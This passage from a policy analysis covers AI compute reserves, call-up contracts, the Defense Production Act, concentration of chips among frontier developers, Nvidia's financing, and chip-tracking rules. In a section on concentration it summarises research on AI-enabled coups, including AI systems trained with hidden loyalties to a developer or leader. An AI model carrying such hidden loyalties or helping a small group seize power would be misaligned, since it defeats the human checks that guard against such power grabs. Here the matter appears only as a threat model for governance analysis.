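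Machines in daily use stop being a reserve once their users can't do without them. Suppose an agency owns 50,000 accelerators and uses 30,000 for work that can't stop, such as monitoring networks for intruders. The other 20,000 translate old documents and run experiments, which can wait, so the reserve is 20,000. If analysts come to depend on another 15,000 over the next two years, the reserve shrinks to 5,000 without anyone deciding to reduce it. Such a reserve is also harder to measure than oil in a cavern, because an official would have to ask every user which jobs could really be stopped, and few users would volunteer theirs.

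**Speed of release.** Oil can reach the market about 13 days after the president orders a sale. A running cluster could switch to new work within minutes if the right model is already installed and its users have permission. Permission was a problem in 2026, when the White House chief of staff had to authorise the NSA to go on using Anthropic's model because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the NSA, so even with the chips, the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models. A useful reserve would therefore need contracts for several models, signed in advance, as well as machines.

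Filling a compute reserve in 2026 would have meant joining the queue during a shortage, whereas the government can buy oil slowly and stop when prices are high. About two-thirds of Huang's cost per gigawatt is for Nvidia's equipment, so the AI Arsenal would buy roughly $20 billion of it. If that order came on top of existing demand and Nvidia had to fill it in one year, it would add nearly a fifth to the shortfall of about $106 billion estimated earlier. If the order were spread over three years, the effect would be modest.

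A government that waited for a glut to buy machines for its reserve would pay less, and a promise to buy when orders fell would make new factories less risky for chip makers. The signs of surplus in late November 2026 might be the start of a glut, or they might not last. The machines would probably not be the newest, but that matters less for a reserve meant to run existing models than for one meant to train new ones.

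The comparison with oil fits best for preparing before a crisis, and worst where it suggests buying something once and leaving it alone. The oil model suits other parts of the supply chain better. Many raw materials keep well, as chip makers' stocks of neon did in 2022, so OpenAI's 2025 proposal is easier to defend on this ground than its later one. A separate 2025 proposal was for a reserve of microelectronics. Manufacturers make many ordinary chips for cars and weapons to the same design for ten years or more, so a stock of those would lose value slowly. The car industry's experience in 2021 shows how much damage a shortage of cheap chips can do.

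### Contracts to call on commercial data centres

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, published in The Hill in April 2026, before OpenAI's letter, Carroll (2026) argued against storing chips in classified data centres. Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was considering a war in which the military had to retrain its AI systems quickly. She argued that stockpiled chips would sit idle between crises, that buying them would raise prices for companies that could use them immediately, and that the stock might still be too small in a war with China. She preferred an arrangement that would let the government mobilise commercial data centres, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

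That fleet dates from the early 1950s. Airlines volunteer particular aircraft, and in return the military gives them a share of its ordinary passenger and cargo business. In an emergency, the head of US Transportation Command can call up the aircraft with the defence secretary's approval, in three stages that range from regional crisis to national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 hours to provide a plane in the first two stages and 48 in the third. Their own crews still fly the planes, and the government pays for the flights.

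The government has activated the fleet only three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. The airlines received peacetime business in return for taking part, so they stayed interested during the long gaps between activations.

In a reserve of computing power, a cloud company would pledge a number of accelerators and receive a share of the government's ordinary cloud contracts. When the government called on the accelerators, the company would pause some customers' jobs, clear the machines and hand them over. Some customers already accept interruptions in exchange for cheaper "spot" capacity, which cloud companies can take back at very short notice. A research experiment could resume from its last saved state, but the contract would have to protect services that people can't do without for a month.

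The price could be quite low. The table compares the two approaches for 10,000 B200s over five years, with one 30-day emergency. The rent of $8.92 an hour and the cost of $59,000 per chip come from the Chinese market report discussed earlier, but the retainer and the doubled emergency rate are invented.

| Approach | Calculation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Own the machines | 10,000 × $59,000, plus half as much again for the site | $885 million |
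| Contract to call on them | 5 percent of normal rent each year ($195 million), plus 30 days at twice the rent ($128 million) | $323 million |

Neither figure includes security, and ownership also requires electricity and staff. But the comparison is fair only if the owned machines sit idle for the other 59 months. If the agency uses them for regular work it would otherwise do on rented machines, it saves $781 million a year in rent at that price, enough to cover the purchase in under 14 months, before running costs.

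Carroll is right to object to idle stock, but her objection doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies' request, because they were short of chips for everyday work. Her design is better suited to a surge in demand. An agency could own enough chips for its normal needs and hold contracts for the rest. The commercial stock is large enough to make this practical. Reserving 100,000 H100-equivalents would take less than half a percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. The contracts would also remain useful if Taiwan's factories stopped, because they draw on machines that are already running.

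### Secret work on machines that outsiders run

Security is the weakest part of Carroll's proposal. Current rules confine classified work to dedicated, government-controlled sites that are staffed by US citizens and never connect to the public internet. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical protection. Carroll would replace separate sites with software that controls who can see the data and removes every trace of it afterwards. Her evidence is that Google Cloud already protects sensitive government information this way, but that information is unclassified and would do less harm if leaked.

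To run secret work on a cloud company's machines, the government would need to encrypt the data so that the company's staff couldn't read it, even during a calculation. Some recent accelerators, including the H100, have a mode for this, which also produces a cryptographic proof of what software is running. Engineers would have to erase the memory and storage of thousands of machines before and after the work. They would also need a secure way to move data out of a classified network and bring the results back. The model would need the same protection as the data, because a model retrained on secret data may reveal some of it.

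Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof but argues that the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis, since retraining might take days instead of weeks. The risk looks greater, however, because a foreign intelligence service would know years ahead which companies had signed up. It could place someone in their data centres to wait for the emergency, when the most valuable secrets would arrive. Any approval would also have to come well in advance, with regular drills, or the security review would take longer than the retraining.

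A safer arrangement would follow the example of the air fleet. In 2021 the airlines carried evacuees onward from bases in other countries, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous flights into and out of Kabul. Commercial data centres could similarly take over the government's unclassified and less sensitive work in an emergency. This would free government-owned machines only if some of them normally did such work and agencies could safely move them to a secret network. Agencies could adopt this arrangement without waiting for research on new security controls.

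### The Defense Production Act

The government could also compel companies to serve it first. Work from Vanderbilt University in 2024 suggested the Defense Production Act of 1950 as a way to obtain computing power for AI. Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before private ones. The company still gets paid, and the act protects it from claims by customers whose orders are late as a result. The act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so it could plausibly apply to cloud capacity.

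A priority order of this kind would have moved the intelligence agencies to the front of Nvidia's queue in 2026, but it would not have produced any more chips, so some other customer would have waited longer. The government cannot impose such an order on a factory in Taiwan, although it can require an American designer to hand over part of what that factory delivers. An order also cannot create a secure building with liquid cooling, and the lack of one was a large part of the agencies' problem.

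Other parts of the act fill some of these gaps. The government can use loans and purchase commitments to pay for new production capacity, much as Nvidia has done with its substrate suppliers. It can also approve voluntary agreements that give competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they plan together for an emergency. Cloud companies would probably want that protection before deciding together which of them would give up machines first.

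The act can also be used against private stockpiles. If the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or hold it for resale above the market price. The administration did this with masks and other medical supplies in March 2020. If it did the same with accelerators, a developer storing uninstalled chips would be far more exposed than one using its spare machines for research.

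The act's main advantage over a reserve is that it costs almost nothing until the government uses it. But an order under the act comes without warning and may be challenged in court, whereas companies would know the terms of a call-up contract in advance. The act therefore makes more sense as a last resort if the contracts fall short than as a replacement for them.

### What governments have bought

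South Korea is one of the clearest cases of a government buying actual chips. In February 2025, its government said it would secure 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year. It then arranged for about 13,000, roughly 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s, through the cloud companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

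The government meant these machines for companies, researchers and the teams building Korean models, so they are ordinary capacity. The first purchase is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, a quarter of what xAI put into Colossus in 2024, and is split among three companies. It could train a capable model but not a frontier one. If the 50,000 were all in one place, they would be somewhat more powerful than the original Colossus, but the government would still be about two years behind the leading developers.

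Britain's sovereign compute strategy of June 2026 is further from a reserve. Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented it as support for domestic AI startups, alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The chip funding may eventually strengthen British suppliers, but it doesn't give the government machines to use in an emergency. Isambard-AI, the large public machine in Bristol that serves mainly researchers, has 5,448 Nvidia Hopper chips, about a twentieth as many as the original Colossus.

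The US president launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the mission had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and had chosen its first 278 projects. That money pays for research as well as machines. Microsoft added $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. At $8.92 per GPU-hour, the credits would keep about 170 B200s running for those three years, so Burt is right to call the contribution a drop in the bucket.

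The Department of Energy's own machines are much bigger. In October 2025, Nvidia and Oracle announced that they would build one called Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, at Argonne National Laboratory.

| Programme | Accelerators | Main purpose | Could it train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, first purchase | About 13,000 | Companies, researchers and Korean models | No |
| South Korea, later plan | Up to 50,000 | Much the same | Probably not |
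| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | Research | No |
| US, Solstice | 100,000 planned | Science | Possibly, one close to the frontier |
| US intelligence agencies | 45,000–60,000, if Congress pays | Running models on secret data | Unlikely, since agencies would share them |
| US, AI Arsenal | 150,000–200,000, if Congress pays | Military work | Possibly, if enough were at one site |

The last two rows use the estimates above. Training would also take data, experienced researchers and many months of uninterrupted computing, so a government that had only the chips would need to partner with a frontier developer. These requirements hardly matter in most emergencies. An agency facing a cyberattack, for example, needs to run the best existing model immediately, which takes far fewer machines than training a new one.

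All six programmes are for everyday use. Solstice could probably double as a reserve most easily, because scientific calculations can usually stop and restart from a saved point. The Department of Energy would first have to decide which projects to pause and who could order the pause, and install the models an emergency might require. That preparation would cost very little compared with 100,000 accelerators.

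## How scarce supply decides who can develop frontier AI

Solstice, the American government's planned machine with 100,000 accelerators, would have less than a seventh of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Only a handful of companies work at OpenAI's scale. The chip shortage makes it harder for others to join them, though a newcomer would need a lot of money even if chips were plentiful.

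### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Most AI compute belongs to companies that rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they held 71 percent.

These figures start from the chip makers' reported revenue. Epoch AI divides the chips among buyers using company statements, news reports and analysts' public estimates. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. It also counts most chips from the date the seller records the revenue, which can be months before the chips are in use, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

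OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so ownership says little about them. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
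| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which helps to narrow the estimate of its total computing power. That total probably excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add about 25 percent. The estimate for DeepMind has a wider range because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other uses such as choosing advertisements. The two ranges overlap too much to tell which developer had more computing power.

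The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but only 12 to 16 million were probably running, since installation takes time. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 percent of the computing power in operation. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images or biology used much of the rest.

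The leaders' share seems to be growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, the first doubling takes about 1.6 years. Neither company could keep quadrupling its compute for long, because a developer that already uses most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as chip production.

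### The division between countries

Epoch AI places 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, based on customs and production records that show which country the chips went to, regardless of who owns them. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but this figure excludes smuggled chips.

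Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Out of 20 million worldwide, the median adds about 3 percentage points to China's share and the top of the range adds 8, so China's true share is probably between 7 and 13 percent. This is consistent with the customs figure. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 15 percent, from May 2025, covered the performance of GPU clusters, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

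Europe's share is less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. Five percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1 million, less than Anthropic alone was probably using at the end of that year.

### Early buyers and reserved output

Even a newcomer with plenty of money has to wait if earlier customers have booked the factories it needs.

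However, no single customer has locked up Nvidia's output. If Nvidia's revenue grows 75 percent in fiscal 2028, as it forecasts, its data-centre sales that year should be enough for about 17 gigawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt. The 12 gigawatts that OpenAI has committed to or planned over several years equal only about eight months of production at that rate. Amazon's two million GPUs are probably between a seventh and a fifth of Nvidia's sales over the two years of that order.

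Large reservations together leave little for anyone else. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have made up about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. Suppose long-standing customers have reserved 90 of the 100 units a factory will make. A newcomer that wants 5 units, a twentieth of the output, would need half of what is left.

A company can still rent chips that another company has reserved. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI says is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. A company that reserves too little can therefore make up the shortfall later only if it can afford a high price.

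### Long contracts and large balance sheets

Microsoft can credibly promise a data centre's lenders that it will still be paying rent in 15 years, but a company founded two years ago can't, even if its product sells well. On Nvidia's August call, Colette Kress said frontier developers were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support".

A weaker company also pays more to borrow, and may not get a loan at all. If one company borrows $60 billion for a gigawatt of capacity at 5 percent interest and repays it over five years, it pays about $13.9 billion a year. At 12 percent, another company would pay $16.6 billion a year for the same machines. These rates are illustrative, but a 20 percent difference in cost would matter a lot to companies that sell similar models.

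The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years. That fits this explanation well, because they could pay for chips from the profits of older businesses. Capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, though, which limits how much more they can fund this way. Google and Meta also use much of their compute for advertising, so the hyperscalers' share can grow without an equal increase in their AI labs' share.

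### Nvidia as supplier, investor and guarantor

Nvidia decides who gets its scarce chips, and increasingly it also helps customers pay for them. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers. The largest known investment is a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, which replaced a letter of intent for $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia has also recruited six large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for developers' infrastructure.

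Nvidia's guarantees are larger than its investments, though it may never have to pay anything on them. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the maximum Nvidia could have to pay rose by $9.5 billion in the quarter to October, reaching $118 billion. Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults and certain other conditions hold. It had paid nothing by the end of that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of the total supports OpenAI's leases at the Portsmouth campus in Ohio. The other $13 billion presumably covers other partners, for whom the maximum was $3.5 billion in the summer.

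According to Nvidia's August commentary, its guarantees for the Portsmouth campus cover the land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The guarantees take effect in phases as the data centres open, with the first expected in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the campus may hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there later.

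The arrangement could be very profitable for Nvidia. At a gross margin of 72 percent, the $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment it expects to sell there in each generation would bring in $108 billion to $144 billion of gross profit. The first generation alone would therefore cover the largest possible payment. Nvidia's risk is a default before OpenAI has bought much equipment, at a time when nobody else wants the site.

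Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, since money from Nvidia comes back to it as orders. She said that demand for the developers' products was real and that Nvidia could move the machines to other customers. That may well protect Nvidia's shareholders, but the arrangement still affects competition between developers, because a developer that Nvidia supports can build sites that lenders would refuse to finance for an equally capable rival.

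Kress said in August that Nvidia would provide "selective" credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts at another frontier developer, and in November that it would stay selective about financing. She expected the developers it supports this way to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, which would be about $185 billion on the November forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's involvement has held down its share price, which may limit how many more developers it supports.

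Nvidia has a reason to favour OpenAI in a shortage. It has guaranteed OpenAI's rent, so it would lose money if OpenAI failed, and late chips would make failure more likely. This does not show that Nvidia serves the companies it finances first, and outsiders cannot check whether it favours OpenAI. Kress described Nvidia as a neutral partner to neoclouds and governments, with no cloud business of its own. The exclusivity clause has a clearer effect, because it will leave OpenAI little freedom to use chips from AMD or anyone else in the first phase at Portsmouth, which is more than twice all the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

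### Higher prices for small users

Anthropic could afford higher rents in early 2026 because its revenue more than tripled in four months. A university laboratory with a fixed grant gets fewer computing hours when rents rise. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal programme for such users, received $30 million from Congress to continue through fiscal 2026. CNAS compares that with hyperscalers' capital investment in AI of about $690 billion in the same year.

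The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' price range for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026. With its whole $30 million, NAIRR could have rented about 2,000 H100s for a year at the earlier price, or 1,400 at the later one. NAIRR also distributes computing time that companies donate, so researchers get somewhat more than this, but OpenAI was using about 1,200 times as much.

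CNAS wants Congress to increase NAIRR's funding significantly, arguing that researchers could otherwise lose access to the compute they need for basic research. The comparison with $690 billion exaggerates the problem a little, since most academic projects don't need a frontier developer's machines. The loss of 600 out of 2,000 H100s better measures the shortage's effect on these researchers, who were already very far from the frontier before it began.

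### What could go wrong with so few developers

The most serious worry is that a few people could gain power that nobody can check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing a country has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work could make that cooperation unnecessary. Davidson and his coauthors worry about systems built to obey a particular leader, hidden loyalties that a developer trains into systems others then use, and a small group having sole access to AI far more capable than everyone else's.

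Scarce compute mainly affects that last danger. The number of copies of a model that can work at once depends on the chips available, so a group with the best model could replace many people only if it also had many chips. If other developers can't get enough chips to build a comparable model, nobody outside the group has the means to resist it.

The situation in 2026 is still some way from that. At least five developers compete, and the two that are probably ahead in sales run mostly on other companies' machines. Google or Amazon could in principle cut off a customer that was plainly breaking the law. The argument would become much stronger if one developer pulled well ahead of the rest, or if a government began directing the leading one. Officials already have considerable influence over developers, as the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic showed.

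Scrutiny also suffers when outside researchers can't afford enough compute. With a few hundred accelerators, they can test a published model but can't repeat its training with one thing changed to find the cause of a fault. For that, they have to rely on the developer's account.

Sharing a supplier also raises the chance that many developers fail together. Suppose five developers each have a different supplier, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five suppliers fail in the same year is about 3 in 10 million. If all five developers share one such supplier, the chance that they all lose their supply is 5 percent. The average number of developers that lose their supply each year is the same in both cases, but sharing a supplier makes a collapse of the whole industry within a couple of decades quite likely instead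 of practically impossible.

In chip manufacturing, the industry is closer to the second case, since nearly everyone depends on TSMC. Nvidia's guarantees also link developers financially. If OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia could owe billions just as it was losing one of its largest customers, and it would probably become less willing to support other developers. Those developers could then lose their financing even though they had done nothing wrong.

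### New entrants, rival chips and open models

Supplier finance has also created competitors. Nvidia takes credit for helping the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale build whole businesses. Nvidia's CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). In Nvidia's figures for the July quarter, their share was 45 percent, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

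This is weaker evidence of competition than it appears, because hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Nvidia lists these rentals among the reasons for the growth in this category. A neocloud that leases its machines to Microsoft adds an owner of chips, but not necessarily a developer.

Frontier developers can also get computing power from chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter and roughly a third of what Nvidia should ship in an average quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at a single campus, so a frontier developer can do without Nvidia for much of its work.

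In-house chips reduce Nvidia's power, but they come from companies that already own a large part of the world's compute. A developer that leaves Nvidia for TPUs becomes more dependent on Google, which is also a competitor. TPUs also use TSMC's wafers and memory from the same three companies that supply Nvidia, so they don't relieve the shortage.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let people use the results of training they could never afford. In early 2026 they trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The strongest open-weight models come from China, which has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. This is the best evidence that a modest share of the world's chips is enough to stay close to the frontier.

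It only partly removes the concern. Companies that publish open models still need large clusters to train them, and they can stop publishing at any time. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, so a developer with a thousand times as many chips can get far more work from a model of the same quality. Four months could also matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up AI research.

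### Hoarding or existing wealth

Hoarding is probably not the main cause of concentration, because a new developer would still need tens of billions of dollars a year to rent the hoarded chips if they were released. Suppose a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 sat unused and their owners put them on the market. Those 2 million would be enough for another developer of OpenAI's size, but renting as much compute as OpenAI was using would cost about $37 billion a year at the April 2026 midpoint of $2.40 an hour. Even at the October 2025 price, before most of the rise in rents, it would have cost about $26 billion.

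Scarcity therefore added $11 billion, or around 40 percent, to a price of entry that was already $26 billion. A company that couldn't raise $26 billion would have been kept out even without the increase. The calculation overstates what a large customer would pay, since newer chips do the same work more cheaply than H100s, but only the comparison between the two prices matters here.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Hyperscalers already owned most of the world's AI compute in early 2024, and their share grew further before chips replaced power as the tightest constraint. There is also little sign that the leading companies deliberately leave many working chips idle. They use their chips or rent them out, as SpaceX did.

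Wealth here means access to capital more than long-established fortunes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all small or did not exist in 2020, and each has since persuaded investors to pay for an enormous amount of compute. Reservations matter most for new companies trying to do the same. A developer that raises $30 billion in 2027 may be unable to spend it on chips until 2028 or 2029, and by then its rivals could have several times as much compute as they do today. Scarcity probably protects the current leaders mainly from well-funded newcomers, since everyone else could not afford to compete anyway.

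### What competition law and public allocation could change

American law gives a rival little help against a company that merely buys a lot of a scarce input. In 2007 the Supreme Court considered a claim that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to ruin a competing sawmill. The court ruled that the sawmill had to show that the high bids had led Weyerhaeuser to sell its products below cost and that it would probably recover the loss later. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a similar claim over its memory purchases would almost certainly fail.

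Conditions that restrict a supplier or customer are easier to challenge. In 1912 a court decree struck down contracts in which power companies had promised the aluminium maker Alcoa not to supply its competitors. The exclusivity clause at Portsmouth is milder, and courts generally accept such clauses unless they close off a substantial part of the market. A clause covering one campus probably doesn't do that. If Nvidia attached the same condition to most of the sites it helps to finance, the case against it would be much stronger.

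The US Justice Department already has several inquiries into Nvidia under way. One concerns Nvidia's licence from the chip designer Groq, a deal that also involved hiring Groq's founder (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). A licence combined with hiring can achieve much of what an acquisition does without the review that an acquisition requires. The department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, so the deal could affect one of the stronger checks on concentration. A broader investigation of Nvidia has gone on for years (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials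 over Hugging Face acquisition*).

None of these inquiries has established that Nvidia did anything illegal. A government victory could stop Nvidia from tying its financing to exclusive use of its chips, which would help AMD and perhaps lower prices. But even a complete victory wouldn't increase wafer production, and a newcomer would still have to find tens of billions of dollars and a place in TSMC's queue.

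Reserving compute for public use could help researchers more than new developers. If the five largest hyperscalers had been required to set aside 1 percent of their compute for public research, they would have supplied about 140,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a hundred times what NAIRR's $30 million could rent. That would allow serious independent study of large models at little loss to the companies. It wouldn't be enough to create a new frontier developer, because OpenAI was using more than ten times as much.

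Reserving enough computing power for a new developer would mean taking machines from customers already using them, and someone would have to choose who received them. An official making that choice could reward friendly companies and deny machines to critics, which is one of the abuses that dispersing compute should prevent. A fixed share for research carries less of this risk if scientists outside the government judge the applications and publish the results.

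## How stockpiles affect efforts to slow or oversee AI

Governments could also use the supply of chips to slow AI development or to check what developers are doing. The best-known case for this is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Chips can't be copied like files, so officials can count them and withhold them. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, and so few companies make the chips that a rule binding those companies would cover nearly the whole supply. The paper also proposes an international register of AI chips.

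Stockpiling weakens some of the ways a government can use chips to oversee AI. Chips in storage use no electricity, so power use doesn't reveal them, and a government can't withhold chips that a buyer already has. It can still count them if someone recorded where they went.

More generally, CSIS argues that export controls can delay a country's AI development but not stop it, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models partly with smuggled chips and chips obtained before the bans. A limit on the size of the main training run would also miss much of developers' progress, because they now gain a lot from better methods and from further training after that run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) avoids this problem by counting all the computing a developer uses for research, whatever the size of each job.

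### How late a sales ban takes effect

A ban on sales can stop a buyer from reaching a higher level of compute, but it does little to reduce the compute the buyer already has. If 5 percent of a company's chips fail each year, it takes more than 13 years to lose half of them. A stockpile delays the ban's effect further. In the earlier example, a reserve of a fifth of the installed base added about 12 weeks, and China's stock of foreign memory lasted more than a year.

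A ban works better if it comes before the buyer can stock up. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Washington currently approves sales of the older H200 case by case, so Chinese companies have had little chance to build legal stocks of Blackwells.

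### How much warning officials get

Long queues for chips can give officials time to react, because developers have to order large clusters well before they can use them. Meta took six months to add even 10,000 A100s, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The table applies the illustrative lead times from the earlier example to a developer that decides to open a new cluster.

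| What the developer already has | Time until the cluster runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 months |
| Servers in storage, but no building or power | 22 months |
| A building with power, but no servers | 14 months |
| Both | About 1 month |
| Spare machines already running | None |

Stored servers don't shorten the warning officials get if the developer still has to wait for electricity. So officials who want to know how quickly a developer could expand should track empty buildings that already have power, as well as chips.

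Officials get this warning only if suppliers tell them about large orders, and even then they may learn little about how the buyer will use the chips. Amazon's two million GPUs, for example, could serve many different developers. Developers can also skip the order queue by leasing chips that are already installed. Anthropic greatly increased its compute this way when it rented Colossus 1, and a warning system that covered only factory orders would have missed it.

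### What checks could establish about idle chips

| Method | What it can establish about an idle chip | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sales | Who bought it | Whether the buyer still has it |
| Location signal | Nothing until someone switches it on | What the chip is doing once it runs |
| Inspection | That it is in the warehouse that day | Whether it leaves the next day |
| Audited record of computing jobs | That its owner reports it as idle | Chips the owner leaves out |

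A location signal, or ping, uses a chip's response time to work out the farthest it could be from a server at a known site. The server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away.

Critics cited by CSIS worry that smugglers could fool location checks with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so it can't make a chip in Shanghai seem close to a server in Singapore. Stealing the chip's key is a more serious threat because the thief could then answer for the chip from anywhere.

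Stockpiles cause a different problem, since a chip that is switched off can't reply. CSIS points out that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once and that some secure data centres have no internet connection, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. For example, a company might have 10,000 chips legitimately in storage and have secretly sold another 500 that it claims are in the same warehouse. None of the 10,500 chips would reply, although fewer than 5 percent of them would be missing from the warehouse.

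An inspector could check for missing chips with little effort by picking 60 of the 10,500 serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If about 5 percent of the chips were missing, the inspector would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The visit would have to come at short notice, or the owner could bring in chips from somewhere else.

It is much harder to find out what a running chip is doing. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Larsen and Dean want developers to log every computing job, sort them by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

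In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 percent of a developer's compute is idle. For a developer as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, that would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI put into the original Colossus. An auditor would therefore have to check that machines reported as idle really were, perhaps by measuring their electricity use. Larsen and Dean count switched-off machines as idle, but their examples are all spares, stoppages and new racks in data centres. A rule based on their proposal should state that it also covers chips in warehouses.

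### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require American chip companies to have a way to verify where their exported AI chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 with a deadline of 180 days for location checks. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the bill would let the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including pings and on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones. The sampling example supports this objection.

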